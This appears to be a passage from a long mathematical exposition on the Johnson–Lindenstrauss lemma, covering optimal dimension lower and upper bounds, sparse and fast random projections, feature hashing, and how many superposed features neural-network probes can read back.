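The eigenvalue argument needs a matrix, so it doesn't extend directly to nonlinear maps. Larsen and Nelson took a different approach in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2016; conference proceedings 2017). They consider a large family of point sets and show that if every set had an accurate embedding into too few dimensions, the sets could be described in fewer bits than it takes to tell them apart.

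Each set in the family contains the origin, the D standard basis vectors and many points y_S. Each y_S is the sum of the basis vectors whose indices lie in a set S of k indices, divided by √k so that it has length 1. Its inner product with eⱼ is 1/√k if j belongs to S and 0 if it doesn't. We take k to be about 1/(256ε²), so that 1/√k is about 16ε. At ε = 0.01, each y_S has 39 nonzero entries of about 0.16.

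Suppose f embeds such a set with distortion ε and sends the origin to itself. Inner products between the images then differ from the original ones by at most 2ε. The inner product of f(y_S) and f(eⱼ) is therefore at least 14ε if j belongs to S and at most 2ε otherwise. Anyone who knows the images can reconstruct every S by checking which of these inner products exceed 8ε. This step does not require f to be linear.

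There are at least (D/k)ᵏ ways to choose each S, so describing one takes at least k log₂(D/k) bits, or ε⁻² log(ε²D) up to a constant factor. The images must therefore contain at least this much information per point.

To turn this into a bound on d, we need to encode the images in few bits. Rounding each image to within ε takes about log(1/ε) bits per dimension. This would give d ≥ c ε⁻² log(ε²D)/log(1/ε), which loses the same factor of log(1/ε) as Alon's bound. A shorter encoding rounds only the images of the D basis vectors in this way. If D is about n/log(1/ε), these take a constant times nd bits in total.

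For each y_S, we then only need to record the D inner products of f(y_S) with the rounded images of the basis vectors. These numbers are at most about 20ε in absolute value, and we can still recover S if each is off by 4ε. They form a vector in a fixed d-dimensional subspace, because each depends linearly on the d coordinates of f(y_S). The possible vectors therefore lie in a d-dimensional convex region, which we can cover with at most 11ᵈ copies of itself shrunk by a factor of five. Recording which copy contains the vector takes a constant number of bits per dimension, whatever ε is.

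All n images together now cost a constant times nd bits, while the sets S require at least a constant times n ε⁻² log(ε²D). Comparing the two gives

d ≥ c ε⁻² log(ε²n),

where replacing D by n changes only the constant in the range of ε that the theorem covers. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that ε lies between 1/min{n, D}^0.4999 and 1. Throughout this range log(ε²n) is at least a fixed fraction of log n, so the bound matches the lemma. When ε is below about √(log n/n), the lemma's own formula exceeds n and the points fit into n − 1 dimensions anyway. The theorem thus covers nearly every case in which the lemma is useful.

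Alon and Klartag (2016), in *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction*, closed most of the remaining gap with another counting argument. They asked how many bits are needed to store all inner products between n points of length at most 1, with an error of at most ε in each. Half of their points are fixed, random reference points. The other half can be any points from a large collection, chosen so that any two of its members have clearly different inner products with at least one reference point. Each choice gives a different table of inner products, so the number of bits must grow with the logarithm of the number of choices.

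For points in T = ε⁻² log n dimensions, they find that about nT bits are necessary and sufficient to store the table. For points in cT dimensions, with c below 1, about nTc log(2 + 1/c) bits are enough. If c is small, this is far fewer than nT, so an embedding from T dimensions into cT would let us store the table in less than the minimum number of bits, which is impossible.

A refined version of the argument works for every ε down to 2/√n and gives

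d ≥ c · log(2 + ε²n) / ε².

Alon and Klartag also show that for some sets of points already in fewer dimensions than this formula gives, the dimension cannot be reduced by more than a constant factor. None of these results determines the exact constants. For 100,000 points at ε = 0.1, ε⁻² log n is about 1,150 and the explicit bound for a random projection is about 9,900, so the theorems do not settle whether 4,096 dimensions would be enough.

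### The exact bound at very small distortions

Between the lemma's ε⁻² log n and the lower bound with log(2 + ε²n), a small gap remained when ε was close to 1/√n. Larsen and Nelson had conjectured that the lower bound was correct and that, up to a constant factor, the best possible dimension is always

min{ D, n − 1, log(2 + ε²n)/ε² }.

*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, preprint, August 2026) proves that this many dimensions are always enough. Although the conjecture allowed nonlinear maps, a linear one achieves the bound.

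For most values of ε, the new formula improves on the lemma's by only a constant factor. With 100,000 points and ε = 0.1, the logarithm falls from 11.5 to 6.9, and the unspecified constant in front could easily outweigh that. The gain is largest when ε²n is close to log n. The lemma's formula then gives about n dimensions, which is no reduction, while the new formula gives a constant times n log log n/log n. For a million points, this happens at ε ≈ 0.0037, where log(2 + ε²n)/ε² is about 200,000.

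Jain constructs the map by repeatedly halving the number of dimensions. For any linear map L, the matrix M = LᵀL satisfies ‖Lu‖² = uᵀMu, and its rank is at most the number of dimensions that L maps into. The task is therefore to find a low-rank matrix M with no negative eigenvalues for which uᵀMu is close to 1 for every normalised difference u between two points. Each halving step starts with the identity matrix in 2r dimensions, which gives exactly 1 for every u, and lowers its rank to r while changing these values as little as possible.

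A Gaussian matrix with r rows achieves this with an error of about √(log N/r) for N vectors u. The union bound makes the error this large because it requires that none of the N vectors exceed it. Jain instead reaches

√( log(2 + N/r²) / r ),

up to a constant, with a random walk that reacts to the vectors as it goes. The walk starts at the zero matrix and moves at random through the symmetric matrices, of which there is a space of roughly r² dimensions. Its endpoint Q determines how to change M.

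When an eigenvalue of Q reaches 1 or −1, the walk keeps that eigenvalue and its eigenvector fixed. When the error for some vector u reaches a preset limit b, the walk continues only in directions that leave this error unchanged. Once a quarter of the eigenvalues have reached 1 or −1, either I + Q or I − Q has enough zero eigenvalues that replacing M by M^½(I + Q)M^½ or M^½(I − Q)M^½, respectively, reduces the rank by at least an eighth.

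Fixing the error for one vector uses up one of the roughly r² dimensions in which the walk can move. The walk can therefore continue even if the errors of some vectors reach the limit b and stay there, as long as the number of these vectors is at most a small fraction of r². So b only has to be large enough to keep that number below a multiple of r², whereas a union bound would require it to be zero. This is why N/r² replaces N in the logarithm. At most six rounds bring the rank down from 2r to r.

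With n points there are about n²/2 differences, so the logarithm in the error is of order log(2 + n/r). When r is a sizeable fraction of n, as it is when ε²n is close to log n, this logarithm is a small constant, while the error for a Gaussian matrix still contains the full log n. When r is much smaller, say √n, the two logarithms differ only by a constant factor. Each halving causes an error at least √2 times the previous one, so the errors over all halvings add up to at most a constant times the last.

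Unlike a random projection, this map depends on the points. The result also settles a related conjecture by Alon and Klartag about inner products between two lists of vectors. They had already reached the same dimension for that problem, but without bounding the lengths of the new vectors.

Jain discloses that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol produced the construction behind the halving step after he gave it the formulation in terms of M and references to related work. A revised version adds that Or Zamir had earlier obtained an essentially identical proof from the same model.

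### Nearly orthogonal directions are an easier case

The hard sets in these proofs contain other points besides orthogonal vectors. Larsen and Nelson's bound for linear maps relies on the Gaussian vectors, and their counting argument relies on the points y_S. In the network model, a basis vector stands for a single feature and a point y_S for an input with k active features. Preserving the distances between all such inputs is a stronger requirement than keeping the feature directions nearly orthogonal.

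For the origin and the n basis vectors alone, Larsen and Nelson cite a construction that needs only a constant times

ε⁻² · min{ log n, (log n/log(1/ε))² }

dimensions. If ε is a fixed negative power of n, such as n^(−0.2), the ratio log n/log(1/ε) is constant and the dimension is a constant times 1/ε², with no logarithm of n.

The construction uses Reed–Solomon error-correcting codes. It starts with a finite field of 64 elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual. There are 64³ = 262,144 polynomials a + bx + cx² with coefficients in this field, and each gives one direction in 64 × 64 = 4,096 dimensions. The coordinates form 64 blocks of 64, one block for each value of x. In each block, the coordinate that corresponds to the polynomial's value at x is ⅛ and all others are zero.

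Each of these vectors has 64 nonzero entries of size ⅛, so its length is 1. The inner product of two of them is the number of x at which their polynomials agree, divided by 64. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two values of x, so no cosine exceeds 2/64, or 0.031. The largest cosine among the same number of random directions would be about 0.11 in 4,096 dimensions, and reducing it to 0.031 would take about 51,000 dimensions. By Alon's first inequality, no arrangement of this many vectors in 4,096 dimensions can have a largest cosine below 0.0155, so the code is within a factor of about two of the best possible.

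Also allowing an x³ term gives 16.8 million directions with a largest cosine of 0.047. As the degree increases, the largest cosine grows faster for the code than for random directions, but at this width it stays smaller for the code until there are roughly 64¹⁹ directions.

The lower bound for general point sets therefore doesn't limit the number of feature directions, but Alon's rank argument does. If the coherence is at most μ, there can be at most exp(Cμ² log(1/μ) d) directions for some constant C, while random drawing produces exp(cμ²d) for a smaller constant c. The number grows exponentially with d only if μ is large enough. By Alon's first inequality, if no cosine exceeds 1/√(2d) in absolute value, there are fewer than 2d directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a coherence of at most 0.011 thus allows fewer than 8,192 directions.

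The upper bound may since have improved. According to the blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI claims exponentially better upper bounds for binary codes at any given minimum distance, and similar results for spherical codes.

### Structured data

Other sets need fewer dimensions because their points are not spread out in many independent directions. For a random projection, the Gaussian width w measures this spread. It is the average, over Gaussian vectors g, of the largest inner product between g and any normalised difference between two points. Gordon's theorem shows that a constant times w²/ε² dimensions are enough for a Gaussian matrix. Freksen lists later bounds of this kind, including one by Klartag and Mendelson.

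For any n points, w² is at most 4 ln n, which recovers the usual bound. For points in a subspace of dimension r, w² is at most r, which is consistent with the subspace bound that Bandeira and colleagues prove.

This bound gives no improvement for orthogonal points. Larsen and Nelson note that these are among the hardest cases, since their Gaussian width is about as large as that of any set of the same size. Codes can still store them in fewer dimensions because they use deliberately chosen directions, while the Gaussian width only describes how well a random matrix performs.

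## How sparse and how fast can a random projection be?

A random projection can preserve distances in the optimal number of dimensions with only a fraction of order ε of its entries nonzero. For some sets of points, no linear map that does this can be much sparser. If no single entry of the vectors dominates, even one nonzero entry per column can be enough. For dense vectors, multiplying by a highly structured matrix is faster, taking about D log D operations. Nobody knows whether this can be reduced to a constant multiple of D.

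Multiplying a vector by a dense d × D matrix takes dD multiplications. For 100,000 points at ε = 0.1, the explicit bound requires d = 9,900, so with D = 65,536 each vector takes about 650 million multiplications. If the vector has few nonzero entries, only those entries need to be multiplied, and each takes d multiplications. If each column of the matrix also has only s nonzero entries, each nonzero entry of the vector takes s multiplications.

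### Why the count has to be exact

Achlioptas's matrix, in which two thirds of the entries are zero on average, reduces the work by a factor of three. His method cannot go much further. Suppose each entry is nonzero with probability q, independently of the others, and each nonzero entry is ±1/√(qd). The image of the basis vector e₁ is the first column, whose squared length is its number of nonzero entries divided by qd. This squared length has mean 1 and variance (1 − q)/(qd), which grows as q shrinks.

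At q = 1/3 this variance is 2/d, the same as for a Gaussian matrix. At q = 1/30 it is 29/d, so we would need almost 15 times as many dimensions for the same accuracy, and each column would have more nonzero entries than at q = 1/3.

This error arises because the number of nonzero entries in each column is random. *Random matrices acting on sets* (2025) compares columns that have s nonzero entries on average with columns that have exactly s. When s is only the average, the column lengths keep fluctuating however many rows we add. When every column has exactly s nonzero entries, all of size 1/√s, every column has length 1.

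In *A Sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform*, Dasgupta, Kumar and Sarlós (2010) add each input coordinate, multiplied by a random sign and by 1/√s, to s randomly drawn output coordinates. They proved that s only has to grow like 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, although the number of output coordinates grows like 1/ε².

Their draws can pick the same row twice for one column. The two entries then either cancel or add up to ±2/√s, and the column no longer has length exactly 1. In *Sparser Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, Kane and Nelson (2010) showed that this version needs s to be ε⁻¹ log²(1/δ), up to smaller factors, and that ruling out repetition removes one logarithmic factor.

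### The Kane–Nelson construction

One of their two constructions works as follows:

1. Divide the d rows into s blocks of d/s rows each.
2. For each column, choose one row at random from every block.
3. Put 1/√s or −1/√s in each chosen position, with equal probability, and zeros everywhere else.

The other construction chooses s different rows from all d at once. Both give the fixed-input guarantee with d = Θ(ε⁻² log(1/δ)) and s = Θ(ε⁻¹ log(1/δ)), where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The fraction of nonzero entries, s/d, is therefore of order ε.

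Let A be such a matrix, with signs σ, and let x be a vector of length 1. Since every column has length 1, the error is

‖Ax‖² − 1 equals 1/s times the sum of σᵣᵢσᵣⱼxᵢxⱼ over all rows r and all pairs of columns i ≠ j that both have nonzero entries in row r.

Two columns contribute to the error only through the rows they share. For random signs, the Hanson–Wright inequality bounds a sum of this kind in terms of its coefficients. If the nonzero positions are well spread, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

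√(log(1/δ)/d) + log(1/δ)/s.

The first term is the error of a dense random projection, and the second is the extra error from making it sparse. Setting both to ε gives the values of d and s above, and shows why s grows only as 1/ε while d grows as 1/ε².

"Well spread" means that no two columns share more than a constant times s²/d rows, where s²/d is the average for random positions. The Reed–Solomon code with 64 blocks of 64 rows has this property, since two of its columns share at most two rows and the average is one. Random positions satisfy the bound for every pair only if s is slightly larger than we want. Kane and Nelson therefore give a second proof, which averages over the positions as well as the signs and still works when a few pairs share too many rows.

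With d = 4,096 and s = 64, two columns again share one row on average. Each shared row contributes ±1/64 to their inner product, which has variance 1/d. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore 0.016, as it is for dense random columns, but the distribution is different. About 46 percent of pairs are exactly orthogonal. Among 100,000 columns, we expect the largest cosine to be about 0.14 or 0.16, compared with about 0.10 for dense random signs. In the sparse matrix, it comes from two columns that share nine or ten rows with all contributions of the same sign.

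### Why s cannot be much smaller

Two columns that share exactly one row have inner product ±1/s. The vector (eᵢ + eⱼ)/√2 then has a projected squared length of 1 ± 1/s, so if s is smaller than 1/ε, a single shared row causes too large an error. Nelson and Nguyễn (2012), in *Sparsity Lower Bounds for Dimensionality Reducing Maps*, prove that the matrix has too few rows to avoid this error, either by placing the nonzero entries so that columns never share a row or by making the contributions of different rows cancel.

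Suppose that n columns each have s nonzero entries, all equal to ±1/√s, that the cosine between any two columns is at most ε in absolute value, and that the number of rows, d, is less than n/10. At least half of the ns nonzero entries have the same sign, so some row contains more than 5s entries of that sign. This row adds 1/s to the inner product of any two columns that have those entries.

Now suppose s is less than 1/(2ε), so that 1/s is more than 2ε. To keep the total below ε for every pair, the other rows must contribute less than −1/(2s). If N vectors of length at most 1 have pairwise inner products below −1/(2s), the squared length of their sum is less than N − N(N − 1)/(2s). This bound is negative once N exceeds 2s + 1, and a squared length cannot be negative, so N is at most 2s + 1. Here N is more than 5s, which is a contradiction, so s must be at least 1/(2ε).

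Applying the same argument to groups of t rows, with t proportional to εs, brings in log n and gives

s ≥ c · log n / (ε log(d/log n)).

When d is of order ε⁻² log n, the right-hand side is of order ε⁻¹ log n/log(1/ε). The bound also holds when the nonzero entries differ in size, provided d is at most of order n/log(1/ε). It applies to every linear map that preserves the distances among the origin and the n basis vectors, including maps chosen for exactly those points.

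The Kane–Nelson construction, with δ about 1/n², is thus within a factor of log(1/ε) of optimal. At ε = 0.1 this factor is 2.3, so the unspecified constants could easily matter more.

For basis vectors alone, codes achieve a sparsity of this form. Polynomials of degree at most p over a field of q elements give n = q^(p+1) columns with s = q nonzero entries each and a largest cosine of μ = p/q. So s = p/μ, where p = log n/log q − 1. These matrices have no negative entries, so, as Nelson and Nguyễn observe, allowing negative entries doesn't make the columns sparser for the same μ, except perhaps by a constant factor.

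### More points than dimensions

Nelson and Nguyễn's hard set consists of n basis vectors, so it exists only if D is at least n. In *Sparse Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2023), Høgsgaard, Kamma and colleagues point out that many data sets have far more points than dimensions. One of their examples is 1.6 million tweets represented by word counts, with a vocabulary of D = 37,129 words, of which a tweet contains 12 on average.

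They keep the Kane–Nelson matrix but improve its analysis. For D well below n, it is enough for s to be of order

(1/ε) · ( log n/log(1/ε) + (log n)^⅔ (log D)^⅓ ).

The proof splits each vector into its few largest entries and the rest. When D is small, the large entries have few possible positions, so the union bound has to cover fewer cases than the n² pairs. The rest of the vector has only small entries, and sparse matrices preserve such vectors more easily. Bounding the inner product between the projections of the two parts takes most of the work.

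Høgsgaard and colleagues also extend the lower bound to D well below n. To the basis vectors they add every normalised sum of log n/log D basis vectors. This again gives a lower bound of ε⁻¹ log n/log(1/ε), which is the first term of their upper bound. The two bounds match when log n is at least log D · log³(1/ε). When D is close to n, the second term of the upper bound is about ε⁻¹ log n, so the bounds still differ by a factor of log(1/ε).

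More recent results concern a related problem, in which the matrix has to roughly preserve the length of every vector in an r-dimensional subspace. *Comparison theorems for the minimum eigenvalue of a random positive-semidefinite matrix* (2025) lists a lower bound on s of order log r/(ε log log r) and an upper bound of order log r/ε, where the upper bound takes d of order (r log r)/ε². *Optimal Injectivity of the SparseStack* (2026) requires only that no vector in the subspace shrink too much, and shows that s still has to grow at least as fast as √(log r/log log r). Neither result narrows the gap for finite sets of points.

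### Feature hashing: one nonzero entry per column

Feature hashing, which Weinberger and colleagues used for spam filtering, sets s to 1. Each input coordinate gets one random row and one random sign, so projecting a vector takes one addition per nonzero entry. An s of 1 is far below the lower bound, so feature hashing must fail for some vectors.

A projection with a single ±1 in each column fails to preserve length when two features have their nonzero entries in the same row. Their columns are then equal or opposite, so the squared length of (eᵢ + eⱼ)/√2 changes from 1 to 2 or 0. If a network stored features this way, no readout could distinguish the two, except by sign when the columns are opposite. A given pair shares a row with probability only 1/d, but with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, each feature shares its row with an average of about 24 others.

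A vector whose entries are all small is much safer. Suppose x has 1,000 nonzero entries of equal size. About 122 pairs of them will collide in 4,096 rows, and each collision changes the squared length by only ±0.002. These changes partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.022, about the same as with a Gaussian matrix. The variance of ‖Ax‖² under feature hashing is at most 2/d for every unit vector, but when a vector has only two nonzero entries, its errors are rare and very large.

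To measure how far a vector is from being flat, we can divide its largest entry (in absolute value) by its length. Let ν be the largest value of this ratio for which feature hashing still gives the fixed-input guarantee. Freksen, together with Kamma and Larsen, determined ν up to a constant factor. He also reports that the original paper on feature hashing claimed a bound on this ratio, but its proof contained an error. When d is a sufficiently large constant times ε⁻² log(1/δ), ν is of order

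√ε · min{ log(1/ε)/log(1/δ), 1/√log(1/δ) }.

If instead we increase d to 2/(ε²δ), feature hashing works for every vector, because Chebyshev's inequality and the variance of 2/d are then enough.

This result also explains the extra logarithm in the construction of Dasgupta and colleagues. Their map is equivalent to replacing each coordinate with s copies, each 1/√s times as large, and then applying feature hashing to the resulting vector. Copying leaves the Euclidean length unchanged and reduces the ratio to at most 1/√s. For the guarantee to hold for every input, s must therefore be about 1/ν², which for small δ is of order log²(1/δ)/(ε log²(1/ε)).

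*On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2024) shows that a random projection preserves the distance between two points if the fraction of nonzero entries in the matrix, multiplied by the effective number of nonzero entries in the difference between the points, is large enough. The matrix can therefore be much sparser when that difference is spread evenly over many coordinates.

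### The fast transform

Ailon and Chazelle's fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform makes every vector flat before projecting it, using a rotation that takes far fewer than D² operations to apply. A general random rotation would also flatten the vectors, but multiplying by its D × D matrix takes D² operations, more than the dense projection that the transform is meant to replace.

The literature calls the transform PHD, after its three matrices. Since D already stands for the original dimension here, we write Σ for the third matrix and PHΣ for the product. It acts on a vector x in three steps:

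1. Σ is a diagonal matrix of random signs. It flips the sign of each entry of x with probability ½.
2. H is the Hadamard matrix, which combines all the entries so that no single one dominates.
3. P is a sparse random matrix that reduces the D entries to d.

The Hadamard matrix H is defined when D is a power of two. For other D, we can pad x with zeros until its length is a power of two. For D = 2, H maps (a, b) to (a + b, a − b)/√2. For D = 4, it is ½ times the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The rows of H are orthogonal and have length 1, so H preserves all lengths.

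The Hadamard matrix sends (1, 0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, ½, ½), spreading one entry over four. But it also sends (½, ½, ½, ½) back to (1, 0, 0, 0), so Σ has to apply random signs first. If Σ flips only the second sign, the vector becomes (½, −½, ½, ½). The Hadamard matrix sends this to (½, ½, −½, ½), which is still spread evenly over all four entries.

We can compute this without multiplying by the whole matrix. We leave out the vector's factor of ½ and start from (1, −1, 1, 1). Taking the sum and difference within each half gives (0, 2) and (2, 0). Adding the two halves gives (2, 2), and subtracting them gives (−2, 2). The result is (2, 2, −2, 2), which becomes (½, ½, −½, ½) after scaling. Each of the log₂ D rounds takes D additions or subtractions. For D = 65,536 that is about a million, compared with 4.3 billion multiplications for a general rotation.

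In four dimensions, half of the 16 sign patterns turn (½, ½, ½, ½) into a vector that H concentrates in a single entry. In D dimensions, only 2D of the 2ᴰ patterns do this to the vector whose entries all equal 1/√D. For any x of length 1, each entry of HΣx is a sum of the entries of x with random signs, divided by √D. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every entry is at most √(2 ln(2D/δ)/D) in absolute value. For D = 65,536 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.028.

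Simply sampling d of these entries would now be a reasonable projection. Bandeira and colleagues describe a version of this kind that can also use the Fourier transform in place of H. But the entries still vary in size, and the known bounds for sampling require more than the optimal number of dimensions. Ailon and Chazelle's P combines several entries in each row instead. Each of its entries is nonzero with probability q, and the nonzero entries are Gaussian. They showed that q of order log² n/D is enough for n points, so P has about d log² n nonzero entries and the whole transform takes about

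D log D + d log² n

operations.

Bamberger and Krahmer (2017) note in *Optimal Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings for Large Data Sets* that this method is no faster than a dense matrix once log n reaches about √D, because q is then of order 1. For D = 65,536, ignoring constants, that requires about 10¹¹¹ points. No real data set is that large, but a proof that covers a whole subspace can involve that many points.

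### A sparser matrix after the Hadamard step

More than a decade later, Fandina, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2022), in *The Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform is Even Faster*, found that the same transform works with fewer nonzero entries in P. They reduce the second term of the running time from d log² n to at most

d log n · max{ 1, ε log n/log(1/ε) }.

For 100,000 points at ε = 0.1, the maximum is 1 and the saving is a factor of ln n, about 11.5. Ignoring constants, P needs about 114,000 nonzero entries instead of 1.3 million. Before this improvement, multiplying by P could take as long as the million additions of the Hadamard step.

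The hardest case for P is a vector concentrated in a few equal entries, each as large as the bound on HΣx allows. For such a vector, some rows of P capture too much of the squared length and others too little. The original analysis treated every row as if it were the worst one, but Fandina and colleagues bound the total over all rows directly. They also give a vector for which no sparser P achieves the fixed-input guarantee. Any further improvement could not treat each pair of points separately.

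Other transforms need more dimensions but are simpler to compute. One uses a Toeplitz matrix, whose entries are constant along each diagonal, so we can multiply by it using the fast Fourier transform. Freksen and Larsen proved that its extra factor of log n in the dimension is unavoidable with the usual union bound. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Method | Target dimension d | Operations for a dense vector |
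|---|---|---|
| Dense random matrix | ε⁻² log n | dD |
| Kane–Nelson matrix | ε⁻² log n | ε⁻¹ D log n |
| PHΣ, original analysis | ε⁻² log n | D log D + d log² n |
| PHΣ, 2022 analysis, for small ε | ε⁻² log n | D log D + d log n |
| Random signs, Hadamard matrix, sampling | ε⁻² log n log⁴ D | D log D |
| Random signs, Toeplitz matrix | ε⁻² log² n | D log D |

Bamberger and Krahmer combine two methods. They first sample somewhat more entries than the optimal dimension after the Hadamard step, then use a small dense matrix to reduce the result to that dimension. When the whole data set is available at once, fast matrix multiplication speeds up the second step, and the average time per point falls to about D log d for almost any number of points.

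For sparse inputs, however, the Hadamard step is wasteful because it turns them into dense vectors. For the 1.6 million tweets, the explicit bound at ε = 0.1 gives about 12,200 dimensions. Projecting a 12-word tweet then takes about 147,000 multiplications with a dense matrix and about 15,000 with a sparse one where s = εd, while the Hadamard step alone takes a million additions.

### Could it take linear time?

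Reading a dense vector takes D steps, so no method can be faster. The fastest known transforms with the optimal target dimension take at least about D log d steps for arbitrary vectors. *Barriers for Faster Dimensionality Reduction* (Fandina, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2022) proves a lower bound of order d log d for a large class of methods, which exceeds linear time in D when D is only a constant factor larger than d.

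The class consists of linear algorithms that repeatedly take weighted sums of two earlier numbers, with weights between −1 and 1, and divide the output by a common factor at the end. This factor must be at least a fixed power of d, as it is in most known constructions. The matrix before the division must therefore contain a square block with a very large determinant. Morgenstern showed that each step can at most double the largest such determinant, so reaching the required size takes about d log d steps.

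One known method outside this class repeatedly picks two coordinates at random and rotates the vector in the plane they span. It still needs at least about D log D rotations, because with fewer, some coordinate would probably never be picked.

Proving the bound without the condition on the final division would be much harder. Researchers have tried since the 1970s to prove a superlinear lower bound for general linear algorithms that compute an explicit matrix, and nobody has succeeded. A linear-time transform therefore remains possible, but it would have to work differently from most known ones.

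### Features that are written to only a few neurons

If each entry of a network's activation vector is the activity of one neuron, then a feature whose direction has s nonzero entries is stored across s neurons. With 100,000 features, 4,096 neurons and s = 64, each neuron helps store about 1,560 features, and the typical cosine between two feature directions is the same as if every feature used every neuron.

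Nelson and Nguyễn's argument applies directly to these feature directions. If all nonzero entries have the same size and there are more than ten times as many features as neurons, each feature must use at least 10 neurons to keep the coherence at or below 0.05. If the coherence and s stay fixed while the number of features m grows, the number of neurons must grow like a power of m rather than like its logarithm.

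A uniform guarantee rules out sparse directions almost entirely. Suppose one matrix must preserve the length of every vector with at most k active features, to within a small constant relative error, using the fewest possible dimensions, on the order of k log(m/k). Nelson and Nguyễn prove that when k is well below m, s must be of the same order as d. If the columns were sparser, some group of features would have directions with the same signs in the same neurons, and activating those features together would produce a vector that is much too long.

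Sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the activation space changes s but preserves every cosine. Sparse feature directions therefore matter only where individual coordinates mean something, for instance because each connection uses resources.

Allen-Zhu, Gelashvili and colleagues ask in *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Compression with Neuroscience-Based Constraints* (2014) whether random synapses could carry out a random projection where many neurons feed into fewer. The optic nerve is one such place, with about a hundred photoreceptors for every nerve fibre. Each column of the projection matrix lists one neuron's outgoing connections. The column must be sparse, because a neuron has at most a few thousand connections. It must also be sign-consistent, meaning that all its nonzero entries have the same sign, because almost every neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets.

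Their construction picks s random rows for each column, as before, but gives all the nonzero entries in a column the same random sign. They prove that s = Θ(ε⁻¹ log(1/δ)) is still enough, but d rises to Θ(ε⁻² log²(1/δ)). They also show that, when δ is a fixed negative power of D, no distribution over sign-consistent matrices can do better except by smaller logarithmic factors.

To see where the second logarithm comes from, take an input with k equally active features, scaled to length 1. Averaged over the positions of the nonzero entries, the error in its squared length is

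(s/d) · ( (σ₁ + … + σₖ)²/k − 1 ),

where σᵢ is the sign of column i. With probability about δ, the signs are unbalanced enough for the fraction to reach the order of log(1/δ). Keeping the error below ε then requires d to be at least about s log(1/δ)/ε. Putting in the value of s gives ε⁻² log²(1/δ).

If all the signs are positive, the fraction is k and the error is (s/d)(k − 1). With s = 64 and d = 4,096, the squared length doubles on average when 65 features are active. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that matrices with no negative entries need at least D/2 dimensions for typical choices of ε and δ, and conclude that inhibition is crucial for this kind of compression. Their theorem removes a mathematical objection to the idea that the brain uses random projections, but it isn't evidence that the brain does.

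The Reed–Solomon directions have the same weakness. They are nearly orthogonal, with a coherence of 0.031, but none of their entries is negative, so the average inner product between two of them is 1/64. If 33 features are active with value 1, the other 32 add about ½ on average to each one's readout. Giving each direction a random sign would leave the coherence unchanged, but the 32 contributions would partly cancel and typically total about 0.12 in absolute value.

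## How many features can be read back from a random projection?

For a single input with k active features, a random projection into d dimensions lets linear probes read all m features with high probability if d is a large enough multiple of k log m. If one matrix has to work for every input with at most k active features, d must grow almost as fast as k². In both cases, m can still grow exponentially with d as long as k stays fixed. The second requirement is stricter because the interference from the active features mostly cancels on a typical input but all has the same sign on some rare inputs.

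### How interference adds up

In the random-projection model, the activation vector is Az. Here the entries of A are random signs divided by √d, so every feature direction aᵢ has length exactly 1. The simplest probe for feature i is the inner product of Az with aᵢ. It equals zᵢ plus interference, the sum of zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over the other active features j.

Suppose k features are active with value 1 and feature i is not among them. The probe should return 0, but it returns the sum of k cosines. These cosines are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so their sum has variance k/d and the typical interference is √(k/d). In the worst case, all k cosines have the same sign and a magnitude equal to the coherence μ, so the interference is kμ.

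For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions with 50 active at once, the typical interference is 0.11. The coherence is also about 0.11, so the worst-case bound kμ is about 5.3. No input reaches this bound, because few pairs of directions have a cosine near the maximum. But for any given feature, activating the 50 others whose directions have the largest cosines with it makes the probe return about 2.8, so an absent feature looks almost three times as strong as a present one. A random set of 50 features would almost never do this, since 2.8 is 25 standard deviations from zero.

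The typical cosine between two features is 1/√d. If k interference terms of this size add up like a random walk, k only needs to be less than d. The usual statement of the lemma bounds only the largest error, so it is easy to mistake a bound such as √(8 ln m/d) for the typical interference. The same calculation would then give the stricter limit k < d/(8 ln m).

If all m readouts have to be correct at once, the width must grow with log m, because each additional readout is another chance for an error. In the example above, only about six readouts in a million are wrong by more than 0.5, but with 100,000 features to read, that is still about 0.6 wrong readouts per input.

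The estimate is also wrong when there is no superposition. For 100 features in 100 dimensions, it allows only two active features, but with orthogonal directions all 100 could be active without interference. Calculations with random directions apply only to such directions, and a better arrangement may allow more active features.

When features can take values other than 0 and 1, k is only a rough measure of how much interference to expect. The typical interference is the length of z divided by √d, while the worst-case bound is μ times the sum of the absolute values |zⱼ|. A thousand features with value 0.01 give the same worst-case bound as ten features with value 1, but they cause less typical interference than one such feature. In *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation*, Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff (2012) prove that, for matrices that have to work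 for every input, estimating each entry of a vector with an error proportional to this sum of absolute values is equivalent to estimating inner products. A matrix with low coherence solves both problems.

### One input or every input

Both scalings follow from the inner-product form of the lemma, which bounds the difference between ⟨Ax, Ay⟩ and ⟨x, y⟩ by ε‖x‖‖y‖. Let x be the basis vector eᵢ and y the feature vector z. Then ⟨x, y⟩ is the true value zᵢ, and ⟨Ax, Ay⟩ is the probe's readout. If k features are active with values 1 or −1, z has length √k, so the readout error is at most ε√k. Setting ε = η/√k keeps this error to at most η.

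For a single z that we fix before drawing A, the bound has to hold for only m pairs of vectors, one for each basis vector. This takes a constant times log m/ε² dimensions, which is

d of order k log m / η².

To cover every input, we have to include every choice of k features and every pattern of signs. The logarithm of the number of such inputs is of order k log(m/k) when k is much smaller than m. Putting this in place of log m gives

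d of order k² log(m/k) / η²,

which is at most of order k² log m/η². Inputs with values between −1 and 1 add no further cases. For a given set of active features, the readout error is a linear function of their values, so it is largest when every value is 1 or −1.

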